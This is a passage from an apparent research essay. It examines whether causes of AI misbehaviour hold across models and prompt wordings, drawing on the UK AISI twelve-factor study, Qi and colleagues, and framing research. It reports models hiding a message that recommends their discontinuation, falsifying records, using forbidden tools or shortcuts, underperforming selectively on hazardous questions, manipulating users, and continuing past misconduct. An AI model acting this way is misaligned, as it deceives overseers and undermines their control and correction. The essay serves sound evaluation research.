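Ariel and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only the lengths of the answers. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, F its forced accuracy, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the requested accuracy is wC + (1 − w)F. Subtracting this from C gives the gain against the requested baseline:

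C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F).

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. Across the 29 models, the correction reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 84 to 24 on MATH-500, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

The correction did not help on HotpotQA, which asks factual questions about several Wikipedia passages. The answers there are often long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning, and the judge found reasoning in only a fifth of the answers over 16 tokens. Chain-of-thought prompting also added less than one point for the typical model, so very small errors could change the order. The correction relies on answer length to detect reasoning, which works on mathematics but fails elsewhere.

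A contaminated control can even reverse the direction of an effect. Before asking the real question, Ariel and colleagues showed models five solved GSM8K questions with answers but no working. The examples lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points within the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 within the forced baseline. They led the models to answer briefly, which cut the share of long answers from 44% to 4% and removed the unrequested reasoning that had been helping them. Two teams using different baselines could therefore publish opposite findings about the same models.

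Both baselines measure real effects. The requested baseline shows what happens when a user adds an instruction to reason, and the forced baseline comes closer to measuring the effect of the reasoning itself. The 2.7 points matter to a company that lets its models answer freely. Forcing an answer also has side effects. One model, which rarely wrote out any working, scored 51% on MATH-500 when the researchers began its reply and 36% when it answered on request. People therefore disagree about who benefits from chain-of-thought prompting partly because they have measured different interventions under one name.

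The office experiment could suffer from the same problem. Suppose the notice has a true effect of fifteen points, but 40% of the control runs contain another message that already suggests the company will replace the assistant, and this message has the same effect as the notice. The measured effect would be 0.6 × 15, or nine points. A model that notices such hints would appear less sensitive to threats than one that overlooks them.

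### Choosing the scenario that misbehaves most

Researchers who study misbehaviour often have to search for it. Most of the simulated tasks that Järviniemi and colleagues first built produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the team modified them until some appeared. They consider this acceptable when the aim is only to show that a safeguard can fail, but when the aim is to find the cause, it leads to an error they call circular analysis.

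In their example, researchers write a scenario that threatens the model with discontinuation, but the model does not misbehave. They revise the scenario repeatedly until it does, then remove the threat, see less misbehaviour, and conclude that the threat was responsible. But they had selected the scenario for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour, so almost any change would tend to lower that rate, an effect known as regression to the mean.

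The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. A team writes 20 drafts of the office scenario, all containing the replacement notice, and runs each draft 20 times. The notice has no effect, and the assistant withholds the criticism with a probability of 5% in every draft. A typical draft should therefore produce one case. The chance that a given draft produces three or more is only about 7.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

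1 − (1 − 0.075)²⁰ ≈ 0.79.

About four times in five, the draft with the highest measured rate shows 15% or more. The team selects that draft, deletes the notice and reruns the draft, and the rate returns to about 5%. A rerun with the notice still in place would also have given about 5%, but the comparison makes the notice appear to have tripled the rate, with an odds ratio of about 3.4.

Three cases in 20 runs against one in 20 would not pass a standard test of significance, so a careful team would not publish it. But a longer search tends to turn up larger differences by chance. With 200 drafts instead of 20, the highest observed rate would be at least 20% about 96% of the time.

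Selection effects of this size occur in practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and kept a new version whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. They then tested the final instructions on 600 new questions. When selection used 16 questions, the winning score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the new questions. When it used 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang selected for accuracy, but selecting for misbehaviour raises the same statistical problem.

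Rerunning the chosen draft with and without the notice removes the error caused by lucky runs, but the draft's true rate may still be high only because of an accidental combination of phrases. Suppose that rate is 15% and nearly any edit would lower it to 5%. Repeated tests would keep giving 15% with the notice and 5% without it, even though deleting an equally long message about the car park would lower the rate just as much. Only an experiment that includes such an irrelevant edit would show that the threat in the notice has no special role.

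Järviniemi and colleagues took precautions against both problems. While revising their scenarios, they tested each change on random combinations of their twelve factors and on randomly chosen models, aiming to raise the average rate of misbehaviour rather than the rate in one promising case. They were responding partly to Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who, in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language and call for fewer anecdotes and better control conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues think their precautions protect their comparisons between factors, but they do not claim that scenarios built to provoke misbehaviour resemble ordinary use.

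### What remains when measurement is sound

Researchers can often tell these errors apart after a result fails to transfer. If scoring is responsible, rescoring the saved outputs of both experiments should make the results agree. To check for a contaminated control, researchers can count how often the supposed cause appears in the control runs. An effect that came from lucky runs should shrink when the original experiment is repeated on the original model. If the effect persists there but is still absent from the new model, a difference between the models becomes a much more likely explanation.

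Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, followed nearly this procedure with prompts for classifying text, for example by whether a comment is toxic. They used software that writes many candidate prompts, tests them and keeps the best. They measured how much each prompt improved accuracy for the group of texts the model had classified worst, such as comments about one identity or in one language. On one benchmark, the best of 36 prompts improved the lowest group accuracy by 1.9 points. By chance alone, the best of 36 would have gained 2.7 points on average, so selection alone is enough to explain the apparent improvement.

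Four other prompts produced statistically significant gains for the group that started out worst. Marchenko and Somov gave these prompts, unchanged, to two models from other developers that had been about as accurate as the original model with the starting prompt. None of the four gains appeared on either model, and two of the prompts caused significant losses. Selection can exaggerate a gain that later shrinks towards zero, but it does not turn a gain into a significant loss. The baselines, which were similar, and the correct labels, which came from people, do not explain the reversals either. The software appears to have fitted the prompts to the model on which it found them.

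That case is extreme because the software had searched for wordings that suited one model, and nobody tunes an ordinary replacement notice this way. But researchers who revise a scenario until one model misbehaves are also fitting a prompt to one model. Even if the effect survives every retest on that model, Marchenko and Somov's experience is a reason to doubt that it will carry over to another.

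Some sensitivity to wording remains even with better scoring. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning, and report the average drop in accuracy under the most damaging change of each type. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points under paraphrasing, which fits the argument of Hua and colleagues, but 6.5 points under word-level changes such as typing errors. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 and 9.3 points respectively. These numbers are probably somewhat too high, because Romanou and colleagues selected the most damaging changes and ran each prompt only once. But those two choices are unlikely to account for all of a six-point or nine-point loss.

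Better measurement can also make models look less alike. Ariel and colleagues examined how the gain from chain-of-thought prompting changes with a model's direct-answer accuracy. On MATH-500, each additional point of direct accuracy went with only 0.03 points of additional gain under the requested baseline, but with 1.07 under the forced baseline. The contaminated control had hidden a large difference between weaker and stronger models. Similarly, one of Marchenko and Somov's prompts improved accuracy on Amharic by 6.1 points, but the standard statistic, which compares the lowest group accuracy before and after, showed only a non-significant rise of 2.4 points because German had become the lowest group. Because poor measurement can hide differences as well as create them, it doesn't justify a general presumption that models are steadier than they look.

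Järviniemi and colleagues found that irrelevant material had opposite effects in Anthropic's and Meta's models, a result that is harder to classify. Their study covered more than 600,000 runs and guarded against circular analysis, so small samples or a lucky choice of scenarios are unlikely to explain the difference. However, Järviniemi and colleagues are less confident in their comparisons between models than in the effects they measured within each model, because the models also differ in ability, how often they misbehave, and how often they recognise a test.

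## The case that some causes hold across models

Two models can misbehave at very different rates and still respond to the same features of a situation. A conflict between an assistant's stated goal and its company's plans, for example, might make both withhold more messages. Järviniemi and colleagues defend studying models through such responses. They think of a model as having many latent properties, such as a tendency to act more harmfully under threat. Researchers can't observe these properties directly but can infer them from how behaviour changes when one feature of the situation changes.

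A model that resists shutdown in a scenario built by researchers may not have a general tendency towards self-preservation. The researchers may only have found a text that produces strange behaviour, and with enough searching they could find one for almost any behaviour. Varying the threat helps separate the two explanations, because a model that tends to preserve itself should interfere with people's plans less often when nothing threatens it.

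### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi and colleagues registered their questions and methods in advance, then built 11 environments, simulated tasks in which a model has an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning acting on its own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. In one environment, which resembles the office assistant, the model decides which workplace chat messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. In another, an employee asks the model to email a colleague an objection to an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned act is failing to send it. Other environments involve filtering spam, reviewing security alerts and checking the work of copies of the model. Three of the 11 are adapted from a 2025 study in which models resorted to blackmail.

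The team varied twelve factors.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions about avoiding actions people would not want |
| Whether people in the scenario have a conflicting goal | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether the model faces replacement or a milder threat | Instructions on how to reason |
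| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of material irrelevant to the task |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its aim | Date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether people can see its written reasoning | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

The strategic factors would matter to an agent that chooses actions for their consequences. They come from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. The non-strategic factors provide a comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division between the two groups as a judgement call.

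In each run, software chose the value of every factor at random and independently of the others, so that one factor's effect would not be mistaken for another's. It chose some values more often than others, and 75% of runs contained a goal conflict, because the team expected more unsanctioned behaviour in those runs. The full experiment consisted of 628,653 runs of 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

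The analysis rests on one equation, a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action | F₁, …, F₁₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors in a particular run, such as "conflict" or "no conflict". Each function c assigns a number to every value of its factor, and a higher number means more unsanctioned behaviour. The intercept b sets the overall level for a given model and environment. Rewriting the equation in terms of odds makes it easier to read:

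odds = exp(b) × exp(c₁(F₁)) × … × exp(c₁₂(F₁₂)).

Each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour, and the odds ratio for goal conflict is exp(c(conflict) − c(no conflict)). *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of its own study, reports that goal instructions and goal conflict each multiply the odds by roughly 1.5. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs with neither, adding a goal conflict would raise the rate to about 7.3%, and adding a goal instruction as well would raise it to about 10.6%. If an instruction to consult people then halved the odds, the rate would fall to about 5.6%.

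The equation also makes the idea of lasting causes precise. In its strong version, b changes from model to model but the functions c do not, so the size of every effect transfers. In a weaker version, the sizes change too, and only the direction of some effects stays the same.

### What carried over

The rates varied widely between models. In the workplace chat environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro suppressed the message recommending its discontinuation in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 22% and Llama 3.3 in 2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did so, in more than 300 runs each.

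Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the equation separately to each of the 253 pairs of a model and an environment, then checked whether each factor's statistically significant effects went in the direction they had expected. Goal instructions and goal conflict raised unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of the pairs where their effect was significant. Threats and claims about the privacy of the model's reasoning were less consistent. Oversight and the efficacy of the action were less consistent still, and had a large effect less often. Among the non-strategic factors, the instructions mostly worked as written, while irrelevant material, dates and tag names showed no notable consistency.

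If directions were random, only about half would match expectations, so 92% is strong evidence of a general pattern. This result supports the claim that when goal conflict makes a detectable difference, it nearly always increases unsanctioned behaviour, but not that goal conflict affects 92% of models. In 74 of the 253 pairs, the model never misbehaved, so no factor could have shown an effect. The fits are also not fully independent, since the 11 environments derive from six base scenarios and the 23 models come from four companies. The count of directions was an additional analysis, outside the team's three registered research questions.

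The sizes of the effects were much less stable. Järviniemi and colleagues considered four environments ambiguous, because a well-meaning model might take the actions they had counted as unsanctioned. When they excluded these environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models, though the results on the direction of the effects hardly changed.

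Much of the shrinkage came from the chip-purchase environment, where goal conflict had a very large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the employee for clarification first when there was one. In a published example, Sonnet 4.5 weighed the employee's authority against a standing instruction to be wary of actions that could harm the company, and decided to raise its concerns. The researchers had reason to count this as a failure to comply because the purchase was urgent, but they also accept that a sharper conflict is a good reason to check with the user. Goal conflict can therefore cause models to leave the email unsent without causing disloyalty.

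This weakens the study's most suggestive trend, that more capable models appeared more sensitive to goal conflict. That result depends heavily on one environment where the behaviour has an innocent explanation.

The richer versions of the environments added irrelevant material, for example 16 emails to filter instead of 8, or 6 false security alerts instead of 2. Anthropic's and Meta's models responded to it in opposite ways, so even the direction of the effect did not transfer. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the effect varies more with model family than with capability.

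### How much the strategic factors explain

The team also asked how much of the explained behaviour was due to strategic factors. For each model, they measured how much the equation's fit improved with the strategic factors alone (A′), with the non-strategic factors alone (B′) and with all twelve (C′). The strategic share is then

(A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′.

This averages what the strategic factors add by themselves and what they add once the others are in the equation. For instance, if they added 60 units by themselves and 50 after the others, out of a total improvement of 100, the strategic share would be 55%.

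Most of the 17 models with enough data had a share between 30% and 70%. The share showed no clear trend with capability, whether capability was measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete or by a general index. Models therefore seem to respond both to incentives and to features that have little to do with incentives, and the balance does not obviously shift as models improve.

The percentages divide up only the variation that the equation explains, so they are easy to over-read. The team ran some factor combinations 30 times each to estimate how predictable the behaviour was in principle. For the few pairs of models and environments they checked, an extended equation with environment-specific details captured about half of the predictable variation on average. The twelve factors alone often captured much less. UK AISI also notes that a different choice of factors might have produced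 a different split.

### Pooled estimates assume transfer

Many of the study's headline effects come from fitting the equation to several models and environments at once. These pooled fits give each pair of model and environment its own intercept b but use the same functions c for all pairs. They therefore assume that effects are the same across pairs, even though baselines can differ. The warning from König and colleagues about averages over model families also applies here.

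Pooled fits therefore can't show that an effect transfers. A single fit to Anthropic's and Meta's models would give one estimate for the effect of irrelevant material, somewhere between the increase in one company's models and the decrease in the other's, and would describe neither company's models. Testing transfer requires comparing separate fits, as the count of directions does. Järviniemi and colleagues also published each factor's effect for each model, although those estimates still pool the environments.

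Separate fits each have less data, so many will be inconclusive. A compromise is to give each model its own sensitivity to each factor, and to treat its sensitivity in a given environment as a draw from a distribution around that value. Järviniemi and colleagues call this more principled than their own method, but say it would have required many more environments than they could build.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, takes a related approach with 14 models. It fits an equation with shared coefficients plus a deviation for each model, and a penalty keeps the deviations small unless the data support them. A model with little data will therefore seem to respond much like the others. The paper presents this analysis as descriptive and bases its main conclusions on direct comparisons between paired conditions.

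The twelve-factor equation also makes the simplifying assumption that no factor's odds ratio depends on the value of any other. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only a few possible interactions, all involving the efficacy of the action, and found none significant. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why combinations can matter. In its tests of five models as agents, rule-breaking became common only when the agent's working notes had lost the rules and a forbidden action was also available. This pattern appeared in all five models, though at different rates.

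That result is strong evidence of a shared cause, though not a very surprising one, since an agent that can't see a rule has little reason to follow it. Researchers would have missed this cause if they had removed the rules only in settings without a forbidden action, because they would have found no effect. An equation without interactions can still fit such data, since multiplying odds of zero by any number leaves zero, but researchers couldn't use it to predict what would happen in a setting they never tried.

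Järviniemi and colleagues think their evidence is limited mainly by the small number of truly different environments. It was hard to design tasks in which all twelve factors made sense. Goal conflict, for example, varied in only nine of the eleven environments. Scenarios built to provoke misbehaviour already raise doubts, and the researchers note that some models also visibly suspected a test. Much of the behaviour was mild, so the findings might not transfer to more seriously misaligned actions.

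### Paired conditions across three risks

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, compare pairs of conditions that differ in one respect, with everything else fixed or matched, instead of using the pooled equation. They run the same seven open-weight models through every scenario. The design covers three kinds of misbehaviour and 175 configurations, with 39,165 planned runs.

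In the first task, the model fills in a record, such as a tax return or a report of album sales, and misbehaves if the record contradicts the facts. In the second, it has a normal tool and a risky tool that the prompt warns against, and misbehaves if it uses the risky one. In the third, it answers multiple-choice questions, half of them on hazardous subjects such as biological weapons, and misbehaves if it does selectively worse on the hazardous half.

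Qi and colleagues borrow their categories from criminology. Some changes give the model a reason or permission for the forbidden act, some affect which actions are available, and some only alter the stakes. Each cell counted in the table is one model in one scenario, except in the first row, where each is one model.

| Change | Misbehaviour measured | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
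| Instruction to answer wrongly if a correct answer could aid harm | Selective underperformance | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal filing rule that conflicts with the facts | False records | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| Normal tool fails permanently instead of temporarily | Use of risky tool | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Sentence stating a preference for a favourable outcome | False records | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Sentence linking the outcome to someone's interests | False records | 7 | 12 | 16 |
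| Notice that the task is an evaluation | False records | 3 | 20 | 12 |
| None (both conditions show identical text) | False records | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The last row shows how easily a cell moves by chance. Small majorities elsewhere in the table therefore mean little by themselves, although the two sentences about stakes had some statistically significant individual effects, in both directions. Chance is a poor explanation for the first three rows, which contain 43 increases and no decreases.

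The effect sizes varied widely even there. The internal filing rule raised the average rate of false records from 1.2% to 24.8%, but only the album-sales scenario showed an increase in all seven models. The rule also raised refusals from 18 to 210 out of 420 runs. A researcher who measured refusals instead would have concluded that the rule makes models more cautious.

The result for the failed tool depends partly on how use of the risky tool is counted. In three cybersecurity cells, the models often went straight to the risky tool without trying the normal one. If use of the risky tool after a permanent failure counts only when the model had already seen the normal tool fail, use rose in 14 cells and fell in 3. The scenario also offered no acceptable way to give up, because the software answered any reply without a tool call by asking the model to continue.

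The evaluation notice was the only condition that Qi and colleagues applied to all three tasks, so it is the most direct test of whether a condition that means the same thing in each task also has the same effect. With the notice, the average rate of false records fell from 32.4% to 25.4%. Use of the risky tool fell in 13 of 21 cells after a permanent failure, but rose as often as it fell after a temporary one. In six of the seven models, accuracy on hazardous questions fell by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points relative to accuracy on harmless ones.

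The measured number thus tended to fall in all three tasks, but the fall was not always an improvement. Fewer false records and less use of the risky tool are improvements, whereas lower accuracy only on hazardous questions is misbehaviour. The claim that telling models about the evaluation makes them behave better would have appeared to hold in only two of the three tasks.

Even the common direction is uncertain. Of the 12 cells in which false records became rarer, 11 were inconsistent across the three repetitions. Qi and colleagues also chose this comparison as their main one after examining others. They preferred it because false records were too rare in one alternative to fall much further, and the notice's wording varied between scenarios in another. In that second alternative, however, the average rate of false records rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, so the evidence for a single effect of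 disclosure is weak.

### What kind of cause lasts

The most consistent causes in these experiments are information about what to do and changes to what the model can do. Statements about how much is at stake have less consistent effects. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten models working on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Making the official procedure impossible to complete raised use of a forbidden shortcut from 4 to 37 of 210 runs (15.7 percentage points). Describing success as critical had no effect on average. When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 points.

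These averages conceal large differences between models. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 shortcuts in the experiment, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. Each model had only 21 runs with the official procedure blocked, so a model that never took the shortcut could still have a true rate as high as about 13%. The experiment shows that blocking the procedure has an effect on average across the ten models, but not that it has an effect on each one.

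If instructions are among the steadiest causes, the property that lasts across models may be little more than a tendency to follow instructions. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, since the prompt contained the model's reason for misbehaving. The same doubt applies to the goal instructions in the AISI study, which are also text in the system prompt. A model that favours the company's stated mission over an employee's request may be obeying the higher authority, with no aim of its own. Whether the action would achieve anything had only a weak effect, which fits this reading, because an agent that cared about outcomes should act less often when acting would achieve nothing. However, Järviniemi and colleagues warn that their cues about this were subtle and that they don't know whether the models noticed them.

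UK AISI writes that the results support the view that earlier one-off cases were "in part indicative of genuine misalignment", but in the institute's paper, Järviniemi and colleagues avoid the term "misaligned behaviour" because their observations often permit other explanations. Their caution is better justified. An effect in the same direction across many models shows that the factor matters in those models, but several different tendencies could produce that effect, and they would lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

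A cause can also hold across models without holding across tasks. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in six environments, including bargaining, sales and debate, over 13,590 scenarios. It varied the instructions about honesty, the rewards, and how hard it was to succeed without manipulation. In the first five environments, how a model ranked for frequency of manipulation in one environment barely predicted its rank in another, with an average rank correlation of 0.055.

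The most influential factor was more predictable. In tasks where manipulation meant distorting facts, difficulty had the largest effect in 17 of 18 combinations of model and environment. In tasks where it meant misrepresenting future conduct or taking a manipulative action, instructions or rewards had a larger effect than difficulty in all 18. Six of those 18 came from a new environment, an email assistant with a hidden incentive to suppress certain messages. Zaman and colleagues had registered their prediction for this environment in advance.

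With only three environments of each type, the difference between the types is not statistically significant when the analysis treats environments, not individual runs, as the units (p = 0.106). The successful prediction is still better support for a lasting cause than another pooled average would be, because it could have failed. It also suggests that a causal graph for manipulation needs task type as an effect modifier. The graph might carry over from one model to another within a task type, but an evaluator could not assume that the main cause of manipulation in a debate also drives manipulation by an email assistant.

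## Does an effect survive a change of wording?

An evaluator who tests an AI office assistant with one notice that it will be replaced wants to know how the model responds to replacement in general. Customers and other researchers will word their notices differently. The dispute is over whether a model responds the same way to the features that should matter, such as the threat itself, when only the presentation changes.

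In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details, such as spacing and capital letters, in prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Accuracy still depended on format in larger models and when prompts contained more examples, and a format's performance on one model was only weakly correlated with its performance on another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work, including a study of 20 models and 39 tasks by Mizrahi and colleagues, in which paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

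Hua and colleagues showed that crude scoring can produce much of this variation. These studies also mostly measured accuracy, not whether a cause keeps its effect when the wording changes.

### Behavioural portability

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, give the question a precise form. They treat the environment in which a model makes a decision as a pair (x, z). The first part, x, contains every feature that affects the payoffs, and z contains everything else about how the prompt presents the problem. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. The sum of money and the consequences of rejection belong to x. Whether the prompt calls the proposer "Employee 47" or "Player A" belongs to z. If π(x, z) is the probability the model gives to each possible action, its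 behaviour is portable when

π(x, z) = π(x, z′)

for any two presentations z and z′ of the same problem.

Portability is more specific than robustness to rewording, which requires only that behaviour stay stable when the words change. Portability allows behaviour to change when the new words alter x. A portable model may make a different offer if an edit doubles the money, but it must make the same offer if the edit only renames the proposer.

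The definition also covers how behaviour responds to x, and an average can hide differences in that response. Suppose a model offers $30 on average under two wordings, but its offers rise with the sum at stake under the first and fall under the second. The average is robust to the change of wording, but a researcher who measured the effect of the stakes under the first wording would predict the wrong direction for the second.

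Dong and colleagues also prove a link between portability and alignment, which here means doing what a human evaluator would want. If every x has exactly one best action, an aligned model must take that action however the prompt describes the problem, so a model that isn't portable isn't aligned in every environment tested. A portable model isn't necessarily aligned, since it can be consistently wrong.

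The proof depends on what the evaluator decides belongs in x. People may reasonably share more with a colleague than with a stranger, even if the payoffs are identical. An evaluator who accepts this should treat the relationship as relevant, and so should not count a model's response to it as an error.

### Predicting behaviour under a new description

Dong and colleagues wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games, varied the payoffs at random and recorded each model's choices. They then fitted a linear regression to data from some of the descriptions, with x as the only predictor, and used it to predict choices under a description they had left out. They also fitted a second regression to data from the left-out description. If behaviour depends on x alone, the two regressions should agree apart from sampling error, even if a straight line describes the behaviour badly.

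They measured disagreement with the total variation distance, which compares two probability distributions. As an invented example, suppose a model accepts or rejects an offer in 100 test cases under a new description. Two rules predict its choices, one derived from the old descriptions and the other from the new one.

| Rule predicts | Model's choice | Cases, old rule | Cases, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
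| Accept | Accept | 60 | 60 |
| Accept | Reject | 25 | 0 |
| Reject | Accept | 0 | 0 |
| Reject | Reject | 15 | 40 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, expressed as proportions:

½ (0 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.25.

If a score lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the predictions and choices, its average can differ between the rules by at most this amount. In the example, accuracy differs by the full amount, since the new rule is right in 100% of cases and the old one in 75%.

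### How much portability the models lost

Dong and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B), Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1-nano on all seven games, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on three of the games. The averages in the table cover the first four models.

| Game | What the player decides | Average distance | Change with written reasoning |
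|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which gamble to take | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Beauty contest | A number, aiming for a set fraction of the group's average | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Normal-form game | One of two moves, given a table of payoffs | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared fund | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | How to divide money, or whether to accept a division | 0.480 | +0.093 |
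| Dictator | How much money to give away | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | How much to send to a partner who may return some | 0.525 | −0.044 |

The overall average was 0.349. Losses were largest in games where a player might consider fairness or cooperation, which are also the games where it is least clear that the description should make no difference.

Written reasoning lowered the average loss from 0.373 to 0.326, but its effect varied by game. It almost eliminated the loss in normal-form games, where the payoffs are laid out in a table, but made portability worse in the ultimatum game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can help a model find the payoffs, or can elaborate on whatever story is in the prompt. For GPT-4.1-nano, the loss fell by 85% in the normal-form game and rose by 74% in the ultimatum game.

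DeepSeek-R1 did well, with distances of 0.049 in lottery choice, 0.129 in the beauty contest and 0.049 in the normal-form game. But the other models also did best in these three games, and with written reasoning, Gemma-3-12B beat it in lottery choice and GPT-4.1-nano beat it in the normal-form game. The experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning model would be portable in the social games. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and three are small, so the size of the losses may be a poor guide to current models.

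The average of 0.349 also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Before calculating the distance, Dong and colleagues sorted the predictions into 20 bins, so two predictions only a few cents apart count as different if they fall in different bins. Two regressions fitted to separate samples of the same behaviour would also disagree slightly. The average gap in the logarithm of the prediction error, a more familiar measure, was 0.030 without written reasoning and 0.010 with it. If these are natural logarithms, a rule taken from other descriptions made errors only about 3% and 1% larger, respectively, than a rule fitted to the new description.

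Some of the influence of wording is real, however. Adding the description the model had read to a regression on the payoffs explained another 7.6 percentage points of the variation in choices when the model wrote out no reasoning, and 3.4 points when it did. Dong and colleagues measured this on data they had not used for fitting, so chance is unlikely to explain it. People who attribute the instability to measurement can therefore argue that the headline number exaggerates it, but not that measurement explains all of it.

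Rewording barely affects some behaviours. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models which of two things they would attend to first, for example an unprotected watercolour or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Across 262 paraphrases that had passed two judges, none of four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living creature first. This result covers careful rewording and provides little evidence about looser changes.

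### An effect of framing that survives paraphrasing

Describing a risk as a gain or a loss changes a prompt's wording, but researchers can also treat that change as a cause and test whether its effect transfers. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and law. One version of a prompt might give an 80% chance of success and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models each gave a recommendation and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

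All seven models rated the risk higher, on average, when the prompt mentioned failure. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32% of cases, but switched directly between "yes" and "no" in fewer than 1%. The strength of the effect differed between models, with Qwen3-VL-235B changing its recommendation in 22% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 63%. The chance of success was an effect modifier. Mentioning failure raised the rated risk by 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.109 when it was 80%.

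Zhang and colleagues then rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave them to three of the models. The average increase in rated risk was 0.363 points under both wordings. With the conversational prompts, recommendations differed between the gain and loss versions in 34% of comparisons, compared with 7% for repeated runs of an identical prompt. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the recommendation changed in about 7% of cases and the increase in rated risk disappeared. This is good evidence that the effect came from stating only one of the two probabilities.

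This result is some evidence that causes can hold across models. The direction of the effect was the same in all seven models, and its average size held under a paraphrase in the three that Zhang and colleagues tested. But an evaluator could not have used one model's sensitivity to predict another's, or an effect measured at 80% to predict the effect at 20%.

Additional information also changes the framing effect, and the change differs between models. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between a safe option and a gamble. When models saw only the scenario, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording than with the gain wording. Chandramouli and Gernand then let each model read up to four cards with further details. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with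 no cards to 4 with four. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so some of the reductions may reflect better reasons to choose the safe option. A change in the prompt's format may also explain part of the initial fall.

Reasoning models seem to resist framing when the task has a calculable answer. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff and were insensitive to the order of the options and to gain or loss wording, both of which affected conversational models. Comparisons between reasoning and ordinary versions of the same open models suggested that mathematical training was the main difference between the two groups. This supports the result for DeepSeek-R1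 and extends it to newer models such as GPT-5.1.

The protection does not seem to extend to advice. Ge and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model, yet it changed its recommendation in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, and GPT-5 did so equally often. Few of those cases have a best answer that can be calculated, because they don't state how much the user values each outcome. The same contrast appears in the economic games, where lottery choices transferred best and decisions about trust and generosity transferred worst. Weighing a threat against instructions, which some evaluators want to study, is probably more like giving advice than doing arithmetic.

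### One sentence as an effect modifier

Adding a sentence can alter a model's behaviour far more than a paraphrase does. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested how models continue from a record of earlier misconduct. Each of 100 scenarios describes three past harmful actions, then offers two safe and two unsafe next steps. The two system prompts are identical except that one has an extra sentence asking for continuity with past conduct. The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model chose an unsafe step, for eight of the 17 models tested.

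| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
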